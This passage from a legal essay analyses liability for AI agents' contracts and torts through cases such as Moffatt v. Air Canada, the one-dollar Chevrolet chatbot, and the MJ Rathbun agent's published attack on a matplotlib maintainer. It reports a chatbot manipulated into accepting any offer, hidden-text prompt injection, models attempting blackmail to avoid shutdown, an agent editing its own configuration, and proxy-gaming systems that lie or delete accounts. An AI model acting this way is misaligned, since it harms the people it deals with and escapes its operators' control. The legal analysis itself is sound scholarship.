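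In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay find the missing human intention in the decision to deploy the system for transactions. They connect this to the ordinary rule that contracts depend on what people appear to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

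The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable.

Section 14 settles that a contract can exist, but subsection (3) leaves its terms to the rest of contract law. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot promises free repairs for life, which the shop has never offered. It is no defence that no employee read the conversation. Whether the shop owes the repairs depends on how a reasonable customer would have understood the promise. She might well take it seriously, since some makers of expensive sofas guarantee the frame for life. She could not reasonably take seriously a promise to refurnish her whole house whenever she moved. This test is close to the one for apparent authority, except that the court treats the words as the shop's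 own and need not ask whether a separate actor had power to speak for it.

The Act's official comment recognises that this might become harder. It assumes that an electronic agent works within preset programming, but it also anticipates systems able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and invites courts to construe the definition accordingly. The definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents, but it was written with order forms in mind, and an AI agent, unlike an order form, can make up a warranty.

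Under section 10 of the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent can undo the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error and she promptly reports it and returns what she received. A firm whose own system makes the error has no equivalent right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's invented terms was not based on contract formation or apparent authority. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied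 in time, but the airline refused. It conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered him a C$200 coupon.

He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims. The tribunal took the airline's argument about its "agents, servants, or representatives" to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a conversation. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

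In February 2024 the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relies. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and no court has to follow its rulings. The airline also presented little evidence and did not file the part of its tariff it relied on. FKKS takes the case to suggest that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy. That prediction is probably right, but negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly could argue that it had taken reasonable care. It could not use that defence against a customer who relied on apparent authority, because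 careful testing does not change what the firm led her to believe.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a draft for national legislatures and has no force until one enacts it. Under Article 5, which resembles section 14 of the American Act, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 covers who those actions are attributed to.

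Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attribution, for example in the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. According to UNCITRAL's official guide to the text (2025), the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing.

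If the travel firm's assistant reserves the traveller's hotel room in Lisbon, the traveller is probably the one using the assistant for that purpose, even though the firm runs it. The guide states that article 7 does not depend on who counts as the operator and does not displace agency law. Article 7 also does not affect any claim she has against the firm for supplying a bad system. Attribution is only a preliminary step, and other law determines what she owes.

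Article 8 limits reliance on a system's unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if the party to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew, or ought to have known, that this party did not expect it. UNCITRAL's guide describes unexpected actions as those that would have led the party, had it known of them from the outset, to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The article covers programming errors and third-party interference, as well as systems that work as designed but act unexpectedly.

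Article 8 of the Model Law is in square brackets because it is optional. Some drafters thought that existing contract law could already deal with a system's unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. The drafters also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a system acts for it, but left that to judges.

No state is on record as having enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, as of 1 September 2026, has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026). By comparison, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

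In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which validates contracts that automated systems form without human review. The Act modernises the country's law but adds no provision like the newer rules in article 7 or article 8, and it takes effect only on a date the government proclaims.

More enactments of the UNCITRAL Model Law may follow. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, and UNCITRAL (2026) is working on a single text that would combine the UNCITRAL Model Law with its other rules on electronic commerce. Businesses can settle attribution by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms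 for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website instructed its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe every answer as a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe SUV. The chatbot accepted, but the dealer did not hand over the car.

If the buyer had sued, apparent authority would not have helped him. The dealer's only manifestation was to put a chatbot on a website that sold cars at normal prices, and nobody could infer from this that the chatbot had the power to give one away. The buyer cannot have believed it did, because he had dictated its words of acceptance. Section 14 would prevent the dealer from relying on the lack of human review, but there would still be no contract, because a reasonable buyer would not have taken the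 chatbot's answer as a serious offer.

The law of mistake leads to the same result. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, an online shop accidentally listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the shop's system confirmed the orders automatically. In 2005 the Singapore Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

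The answer under article 8 of the Model Law is less certain. The buyer plainly knew that the dealer did not expect to sell a car for a dollar. But the dealer must also show that it "could not reasonably have expected the action", and visitors have been tricking chatbots in public for years. The buyer could argue that a dealer who installs a chatbot today should expect some attempts to succeed. On that reading, article 8 would protect dealers less as the trick became better known. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the dealer should have expected this particular sale. The guide supports that approach because it focuses on the particular action in its circumstances. A dealer that failed under article 8 could still plead mistake, because the article preserves other rules.

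Less extreme prices are harder to judge. If the chatbot takes $4,000 off a $60,000 car in the last week of the year, the buyer has no reason to suspect anything and the dealer has to sell. A reduction of a third might be a mistake or a clearance sale. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a Californian dealer to advertise a Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer had not known of the error, but the California Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale, partly because the dealer had made an honest mistake and would have lost about $9,000 on a car that had cost it $35,000. A dealer whose chatbot made a similar mistake could cite the case. The buyer would reply that a dealer who lets a chatbot negotiate has accepted the risk of bad bargains, unlike one whose advertisement contains a newspaper's typing error.

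The buyer may also be using an AI agent. Suppose he tells it to get the lowest price it can, and it discovers without further instruction that the dealer's chatbot will agree to any price. If he sees the one-dollar price before confirming, he knows what any other buyer would know. If the system completes the purchase before he sees the price, no human on either side has formed any belief about the sale. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated trading, the judges looked to the programmer's knowledge, but nobody programmed this system to look for chatbots that accept any price. Article 8 is easier to apply here because it also covers what the buyer ought to have known. A buyer who uses a system to find bargains ought to know that a new car does not cost a dollar, and he should not be better off because software did the bargaining.

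### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

No common-law court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether an unauthorised contract made by an AI agent binds its user. FKKS discusses two American disputes that bear on AI agents, but neither concerns the formation of a contract. In a *Mobley v. Workday* ruling that *Law at the Speed of AI* dates to July 2024, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a vendor of screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The agent in that theory is the company, which can owe duties and pay damages, and not its software. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about access to Amazon's computers, and no one disputed whether a shopper had to pay for what Perplexity's browser bought.

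A Chinese ruling reported in January 2026 comes closer. The Hangzhou Internet Court considered a chatbot that had given a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court declined to treat the promise as the provider's own because a program could not make a legally effective declaration, the provider had not used the chatbot to convey one, and the user had no reasonable basis for relying on the promise. The last reason would also carry weight in a common-law court, since it is less reasonable to rely on a general-purpose chatbot's offer of money to a stranger than on an airline chatbot's answer about the airline's fares.

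FKKS raises another open question, which is whether a consumer receives notice of terms of use, and gives informed consent to them, when her AI agent accepts them during a purchase. She may never have seen the terms. *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers' acceptance of the terms on shingle packaging bound the homeowners, suggests that ordinary terms would bind her too. But the roofers were people whose knowledge the law could attribute to their customers, and a court would have to decide whether a program's reading of a web page counts as notice to anyone.

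## Scope of employment and departures from the task

When a speeding delivery driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist's claim against his employer depends on vicarious liability, because she made no deal to which the rules on authority could apply. Vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior*, requires no fault by the employer. The cyclist must show that the driver committed a tort, that he was an employee (meaning the employer had the right to control how he worked), and that he was acting within the scope of his employment.

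Scope of employment is wider than authority. Haulage firms forbid their drivers to speed, but a firm is still liable if one of them causes an accident by speeding on a delivery. Otherwise employers could escape liability just by forbidding careless conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and caused a collision, despite the company's printed orders not to obstruct rival buses. The company was liable because he was competing for passengers, which was part of his job.

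An employee can still leave the scope of employment. In 1834 an English judge, Baron Parke, said that a master would not be liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own", and lawyers still call such a departure a frolic. A driver who goes two streets out of his way to buy lunch has made a detour, and his employer remains vicariously liable for his driving. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic, and the employer is no longer vicariously liable.

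### The purpose test

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform work the employer assigned or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside that scope when they begin an "independent course of conduct" that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who acts partly for the employer therefore remains within the scope of employment, as when a waiter hurries a customer out both because he dislikes her and because he needs the table.

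The Restatement illustrates the limit of scope of employment with a junior manager in a fast-food restaurant. A customer swears at him while he is handling her complaint, and he slams his fist into a stack of trays, which scatter and injure her. The restaurant is liable because the outburst was incidental to his work. If he follows her into the car park and assaults her, the restaurant is not liable, because he is pursuing a personal quarrel.

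The facts of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024) fell between those two examples. A McDonald's worker refused two drive-through customers a cup of ice. A few minutes later, one of them called out to him by name as he walked back from delivering food to another car, and he shouted a racial slur at them. He was on duty and on the premises, but the court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable under the state's anti-discrimination law.

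The judges considered the worker's state of mind, but also how extreme his conduct was and what the employer's interests were. The owner had a zero-tolerance policy on discrimination, trained staff in it, had received no earlier complaints about this worker, and dismissed him within a week. An employer that had no policy, or ignored its own, would have had a weaker case. Banning an act doesn't by itself put it outside the scope of employment, but serious enforcement of the ban is evidence that nobody could have meant the act to serve the business.

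### Tests that depend less on motive

In the Second Circuit case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard seaman named Lane returned drunk from shore leave to his ship in a Brooklyn drydock. On his way aboard, he turned three wheels on the dock wall about twenty times each, which opened valves and flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the dock sank. Nobody could suggest how Lane might have thought that turning the wheels served the Coast Guard.

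The federal appeals court still made the government pay. It thought the purpose test had become artificial, and pointed to an earlier case in which a drunken boatswain hit a sailor in his bunk while ordering him to work. That court had found that the boatswain might have been acting in the ship's interest, apparently because of the order. In Lane's case, the judges held that a business cannot fairly disclaim accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". Sailors drink on leave and have to cross the dock to reach their beds, so damage to the dock was a risk of running the ship, even if no one could have predicted that Lane would turn the wheels.

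The court also said that the government would not have been liable for acts that belonged to Lane's private life. It gave two examples: if he had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or if he had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

English courts use a "close connection" test. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held the owners of a school boarding house liable for a warden's sexual abuse of boys in his care. The abuse defeated the purpose of his job, but the owners had entrusted the boys' care to him, and he abused them while carrying out that duty. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts ask first whether the wrongdoer's relationship with the defendant is close enough, and then whether the wrong is closely enough connected with that relationship.

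The claimants failed at the second stage in the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grievance against the supermarket chain, was responsible for sending the whole workforce's payroll data to its external auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and put it on the internet. The court held that publishing the data was not part of the "field of activities" that Morrisons had given him, and that the connection is not close enough when a job merely creates the opportunity for a wrong. The court also took his motive into account. Lord Reed said that Skelton was "seeking vengeance for the disciplinary proceedings" (quoted in Nicholls (2020), *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*). Motive is therefore relevant in England but not decisive, since the warden in *Lister* also acted for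 himself.

### A tort with no tortfeasor

All three tests assume that someone has committed a tort for which the employer can be liable. The law firm Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to technology, issued its final statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable. On that premise, an operator can be vicariously liable for an employee who configured a system carelessly, but not for the system itself.

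*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes that whoever deploys an autonomous machine should be liable for tortious harm it causes "in the course of deployment". It would classify the machine as a legal agent without legal personhood. Huberman argues that the victim could otherwise be left to bear the loss. Negligence requires a foreseeable risk, and designers and users may both be unable to foresee what a learning machine will do. Strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activities is a poor fit because a driverless car may be safer than a human driver.

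Huberman answers the objection that a machine commits no tort by arguing that courts should adopt an "intentional stance". This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining something's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims. Huberman also notes that tort law judges a defendant's outward conduct, not inner character, against an objective standard of care. If a driverless van runs a red light and hits a cyclist, a court can say that a reasonable driver would have stopped, without deciding whether the van has a mind.

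That answer is persuasive for negligence. It is weaker for torts that require intent, because the "as if" description would have to establish the intent that the claimant must prove. Huberman writes mainly about physical machines, such as cars and surgical robots, and acknowledges that the proposed category is new. A court would have to create it, contrary to the Restatement's rule that a program cannot be a legal agent.

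Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that current systems can enter a true agency relationship, because the systems cannot consent to one. But they think vicarious liability may suit systems better as they become more autonomous. They distinguish vicarious liability from a principal's own liability for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent. A claimant who relies on the principal's carelessness must prove fault but need not show that the software committed a tort.

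### Can software go on a frolic?

If a court did treat a system as an employee, an operator might hope to escape liability by arguing that the system had gone on a frolic. There is a simple argument that this can never happen:

1. An act leaves the scope of employment only if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer.
2. An independent course of conduct requires an actor with private purposes, such as a grudge or an errand.
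3. Software has no private purposes. It pursues only objectives that people have given it.
4. Software therefore cannot go on a frolic, and everything that it does while deployed is within the scope.

Huberman writes that autonomous machines' ultimate goals are "not their own", because human designers program them to advance human interests. This supports the third premise. Accepting the conclusion would also spare victims from having to investigate why the system acted as it did.

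However, the argument relies on the software's lack of a mind only where that helps the victim. Section 7.07 refers to conduct "not intended by the employee" to serve the employer. Software that intends nothing never intends to serve its operator, so an operator could argue that all the software's conduct meets that part of the definition. The section also requires that the employee be doing assigned work or acting subject to the employer's control. A system that has stopped doing its assigned work and that nobody can control does not meet this requirement merely because it lacks private purposes. The argument needs another reason for making the operator pay, and the best candidate is the one in *Bushey*, that the risk belongs to the operator's activity.

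The third premise holds up fairly well when a system pursues a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what its operator wants. Suppose a lender judges its debt-collection system by how much debtors pay within a week, and the system starts falsely telling them that the police will arrest them. A human collector who told the same lies to earn a bonus would be within the scope of employment, because the lies bring in the lender's money. A harder case is a customer-service system that has to minimise open complaints and deletes the accounts of people who complain. The deletions do the firm no good, but the firm chose the measure, and an employee who does assigned work badly is still doing that work.

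A proxy that comes from the developer's training is a harder problem, because the operator may never have chosen it or known about it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reject the third premise. They argue that a system's objectives come from its training, instructions from its operator and user, and its accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes the mixture. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

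Such blackmail would not normally serve any purpose of the operator. A claimant could reply that the system was trying to stay running so that it could finish the operator's work, which would make the blackmail an appalling means to an assigned end. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that systems are conscious. If a court were willing to infer purpose from behaviour, section 7.07 could accommodate their view, and the court could find that software had gone on a frolic.

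Hijacking is a clearer counterexample to the second premise. Suppose a firm's system answers email, and a fraudster sends it a message with hidden text telling it to forward the customer list. If the system complies, it serves the fraudster's purpose despite having no private purpose of its own. Employees can also leave the scope of employment by working for somebody else, as when a clerk sells the list for a bribe. But a clerk who sends the list because the fraudster has convinced her that he is the firm's auditor is still trying to do her job, so her mistake stays within the scope.

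A hijacked system could resemble either clerk. If the hidden text is disguised as an order from the firm, the system is more like the deceived clerk. If the text replaces the system's task with a new one, nothing connects the disclosure to the firm's business. Under *Bushey* the distinction would matter much less, since a firm that lets software act on strangers' emails should expect some of them to contain instructions. An English court might be less willing to hold the firm liable because, as in *Morrison*, access to the data gave the system an opportunity to disclose it, but sending the list to strangers was never part of its work.

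### Yao's sorting rule

Yao would keep the concept of a frolic but look for it in the interaction log instead of the software's mind. A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm by asking four questions that it could check against the log:

1. Did a human give the system an overall objective?
2. Do the subgoals that the system stated, or the tools that it used, lead from that objective to the harmful step as means to an end?
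3. Was the step within the system's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party?

If the step was connected to the objective but exceeded the system's permission, Yao treats it as an unauthorised means. The Davos sponsorship is an example, provided the log shows that the agent chose it as a way to get its user into the event. If there was no such connection, or the system adopted a new final aim that it never put to the user, the system has substituted an aim. Yao's example, which draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. The fourth question determines whether the system should have stopped to ask, but does not by itself determine the category.

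Yao uses the term "computational frolic" for cases where a system substitutes another aim for the one it was given. On this account, the user's vicarious liability ends, as an employer's does when an employee goes on a frolic, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. The ordinary law of frolics has no counterpart to the developer's liability, because the victim can sue the employee. Software cannot be sued, so someone else has to take the employee's place, and Yao chooses the developer because it built a system that could drift without a compulsory check.

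The user usually avoids vicarious liability when the system uses unauthorised means, too. Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to the client of an independent contractor, who is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would look first to the developer or deployer that failed to restrict the system. The distinction between means and aims therefore matters most to the developer, whose liability is strict in one case and depends on missing safeguards in the other.

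One objection to the contractor comparison is that it rewards principals for giving loose instructions. Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to answer bad reviews. One owner writes detailed rules and reads the drafts, while the other just types "deal with the reviews" and doesn't check the replies. If both agents publish a libel, the careful owner looks like an employer because she controlled how the work was done, while the careless one looks like a contractor's client. In *Vargas*, however, the Maine court counted clear rules and real enforcement in the employer's favour.

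Yao partly answers this by arguing that a user who knowingly grants blanket authority may have to bear a share of the loss for negligence, and that even an informed waiver of confirmation would not allow a system to fabricate allegations about strangers. That removes some of the reward for granting such authority, but the victim now has to prove the user was at fault, which vicarious liability would have made unnecessary. A user who delegates more saves more of her own time, and it is hard to see why she should carry less of the risk. Yao also notes that a 2025 California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

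The answer to the second question also depends on how broadly a court states the objective. Almost anything can be a means to "improve our reputation", which is a much broader objective than "reply politely to Tuesday's reviews".

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent wrote a post of about 1,100 words attacking him and, as Willison (2026) noted, linked to the post in its response to the rejection. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologised.

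The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets language models act through a user's accounts, and its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to respond to comments and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the complaints arrived, the operator told the agent only that it should "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post.

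The agent's configuration file contained a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to "stand down", not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. An activity record published by The Shamblog shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence of autonomy. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote or manually prompted it.

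The scope-of-employment tests matter only if the agent acted alone, because an operator who ordered the post is liable as its publisher. Applying them also requires assuming that the post made a false and damaging statement of fact, as defamation requires, and that a court would treat the agent as the operator's employee. The agent's lack of wages would not matter, since section 7.07 covers unpaid work.

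Under the purpose test, the operator would probably be liable. Responding to comments and blogging about the work were assigned tasks, and Shambaugh believes that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. That would serve the operator's project, even if badly. The factors in *Vargas* also count against the operator, who had one vague rule about behaviour, discouraged questions and reacted mildly afterwards. The operator's best argument is that the post resembles the junior manager's assault in the car park, because the agent had stopped defending its code and started attacking a person. But unlike a human coder's wounded pride, the agent's refusal to back down may have come from a file that the operator supplied. The argument is stronger if the agent wrote the file's combative lines itself.

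The characteristic-risk test provides the firmest basis for holding the operator liable. Maintainers reject code every day, and an operator who gives an opinionated agent a blog and tells it to respond without asking should expect it to publish something harmful about one of them. As in *Bushey*, no one has to foresee the precise act. The limits the court set in that case would rarely help an operator, because they depended on the seaman's life outside his job, and software has no equivalent. Applied to AI agents, the test comes close to making operators liable for everything short of outside interference.

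The connection between the act and the assigned work is also closer than in *Morrison*. Skelton had no permission to publish payroll data anywhere, while this agent had a blog and instructions to use it. If an English court reached the question, it would have to decide whether the post was a misguided attempt to do the job or something closer to Skelton's vendetta against his employer. It probably would not reach the question, because the agent is not a person who could have committed the tort.

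Yao treats the incident as a mixed case. The operator gave the agent a lawful objective, but the agent drifted toward substituting a different one when it wrote the attack, and its publishing the attack without confirmation raised a question of design. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and which warning signs the operator ignored. A developer or deployer could bear primary liability if the system had no review step before publication. The responsible developer is hard to identify here because users host OpenClaw themselves and the operator switched between models from several companies, none of which saw everything the agent was doing.

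The tests diverge more when the facts change. The table gives the likely result if a court treated the agent as an employee.

| What the evidence shows | Purpose test | Characteristic risk | Close connection | Yao's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him to get its code accepted | Operator liable | Operator liable | Operator probably liable | Unauthorised means: look to missing safeguards and the operator's own fault |
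| The agent had given up on the code and attacked him only to retaliate | Operator probably not liable | Operator liable | Operator probably not liable | Substituted aim: developer strictly liable |
| A stranger's hidden text told the agent to attack him | Depends on whether the text posed as the operator's order | Operator probably liable | Uncertain | Probably a substituted aim: developer strictly liable |

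Shambaugh's injury is the same in every row. Under the purpose test and Yao's rule, whom he should sue would depend on why the agent wrote the post, and he has no logs of its activity outside GitHub. Under the characteristic-risk test, he would mostly not need to find out why, which is a strong reason to prefer that test for software. But it would also make a careful operator pay for an attack that reasonable precautions could not have prevented.

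## What intent means in tort and whose intent counts

Vicarious liability requires that someone committed a tort, and some torts require that person to have acted intentionally. If a chatbot gives a customer false information or a warehouse robot shoves a worker, the claimant may therefore need to find a human who intended it.

In tort, a person intends a result if she acts with the purpose of bringing it about, or if she knows it is substantially certain to follow. Someone who throws a stone at a distant rival has the purpose of hitting him, even if she will probably miss. Someone who lets off fireworks in a crowded lift may only want to celebrate, but the law treats him as intending to burn people because he knows he will.

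The standard case on knowledge is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a garden chair a few feet and sat in it. Ruth Garratt then started to sit where the chair had been, fell and broke her hip. A witness said Brian had pulled the chair from under her, but the trial judge believed Brian, who said he had tried to push it back in time. The judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed the claim.

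The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had not clearly decided what Brian knew. If he was substantially certain when he moved the chair that Garratt would try to sit there, he had committed battery, whatever his purpose. His age mattered only as evidence of what a child of five would know. The judge then found that he had known, and Garratt recovered $11,000.

### Motive, recklessness and negligence

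Motive is a person's reason for acting, and it usually does not affect whether she intended the result. In *Wallace v. Rosen* (2002), the Indiana Court of Appeals quoted a leading treatise's statement that a defendant may be liable for a good-natured practical joke, or even for an act meant to help the claimant. An honest mistake is no excuse either. The *Student Battery Outline* (2021), a teaching document from the Association of American Law Schools, gives the example of a hunter who shot a dog he mistook for a wolf. He had the required intent because he meant to shoot that animal.

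Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person may not notice the risk. Neither is intent. The court in *Garratt* adopted the rule that a person who realises that an act carries "a very grave risk" of contact may be reckless, but does not intend the contact unless she is substantially certain it will happen.

Software makes this boundary harder to apply because it acts so often. A developer that releases a model to 100 million people can be practically certain that it will eventually defame someone. A construction firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be equally certain that a worker will be hurt, but nobody considers that battery. The American Law Institute's third Restatement on torts therefore recommends limiting the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a limited area. Knowing a model's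 general error rate would not meet that standard, but knowing from test results that it accuses one named mayor of bribery whenever anyone asks about her very well might.

### What the defendant must intend

Battery requires an intended contact, but lawyers disagree about whether the defendant must also intend the contact to be harmful or offensive. King's *The Torts Restatement's Inchoate Definition* describes this uncertainty and proposes that claimants be required to prove more than an intended contact. Suppose an operator sets a delivery robot to nudge pedestrians gently out of its way and assumes that they won't mind. The operator has committed battery if intending the contact is enough. Under a stricter rule, a pedestrian would also need to show something like knowledge that people would find the nudge offensive.

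Trespass to land requires only intent to enter the place in question. A man who sends a robot mower across a strip of grass that he wrongly believes is his own has trespassed. If he sends it across his own lawn and it unexpectedly crosses into the neighbor's, he did not intend the entry, though he may have been careless. Computer-misuse statutes set their own requirements for intent to gain access.

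Fraud, which English lawyers call deceit, is the most demanding of the three. The defendant must know that a statement is false, or be reckless about whether it is true, and must intend the claimant to rely on it; recklessness about reliance is not enough. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, writes that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. This is most true of fraud. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Jake Moffatt recovered from Air Canada without showing that anyone had lied to him.

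### What a finding of intent changes

A claimant who proves intent may recover more. American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant, but usually only for malice or conscious disregard of others' safety, so the hunter who mistook a dog for a wolf would pay only for the dog. English courts rarely award punitive damages but may do so where a defendant calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation.

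Intent also weakens some defences. A careless driver who hits a careless pedestrian can ask the court to reduce the damages because of the pedestrian's fault. In England a defendant who commits battery or deceit can't, and many American states have a similar rule for intentional torts. Under these rules, a firm that deliberately cheats a customer can't have her damages reduced because she was gullible.

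The defendant may also have to pay for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), the claimant bought shares because of a fraud, and their price later collapsed because of a separate fraud that was still undiscovered at the time of the purchase. The House of Lords made the defendants liable for the whole loss. A negligent defendant normally pays only for foreseeable kinds of loss.

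Proving intent can hurt the claimant, however, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured expected or intended. This may not matter against a large developer, which may be able to pay without insurance, but a claimant who sues a hobbyist running an AI agent from home may win a bigger judgment and collect less of it.

The time limit for suing can also be shorter for battery than for negligence. In *Spivey v. Battaglia* (Florida Supreme Court, 1972), a man teased a shy colleague at lunch by putting an arm around her and pulling her head toward him. The hug paralysed one side of her face. She sued after the two-year limit for battery had expired, so the defendant argued that he had committed battery. The court let her negligence claim proceed because no reasonable man would have thought such an injury substantially certain. This is hard to reconcile with the view that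 battery requires only an intended contact, since he plainly meant to touch her, but it shows why a victim may prefer to sue for negligence over the same act.

### Five candidates

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false claims about the company's products, and starts making them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. The paper uses the example to discuss a criminal offence, but an investor suing for deceit would face much the same problem. The court would have to decide what a legal person knew, because the system's own knowledge does not count.

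A court might look first at the programmer's state of mind when she designed the system. This works if she wrote the false claims herself, but in the Law Commission's example she may only have told the system to maximise signed agreements, which is an ordinary sales goal.

The operator knows more about where and how the system works. The operator might have been reckless if it realised that the system could lie and didn't care. But *AI and the Law* notes that recklessness may be hard to prove where the company was unaware of any particular statement and the risk seemed remote.

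A third possibility is that the principal's intent when giving the instruction counts. An instruction to "tell them whatever it takes to get a signature" comes close to ordering fraud, while "increase sign-ups" does not, even if the system responds to both in the same way. In this example the company is both operator and principal, but if it had hired another firm to run the system, the operator and the principal might know different things.

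A court might also combine what different people in the company knew. Suppose the sales director has seen that the system promises a guaranteed return, and an accountant knows that no guarantee exists. Between them, they know that the statement is false. American courts have sometimes pooled employees' knowledge like this in criminal cases. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), however, the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the innocent states of mind of a principal and his agent. An investor suing in England would therefore need to show that at least one person knew enough to be dishonest.

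The remaining candidate is the system itself. A court could treat the system as if it had intended the lie and attribute that fictional intent to the company. Parliament could go further and make the system a legal person, an option the Law Commission raises without recommending. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's view that this option may become more salient as systems advance.

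In a 2018 patent case, the UK Supreme Court seemed untroubled by the choice, remarking that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". But a corporation's governing mind belongs to a director or another person, and the Law Commission's example is difficult because the people who run the company may all be honest.

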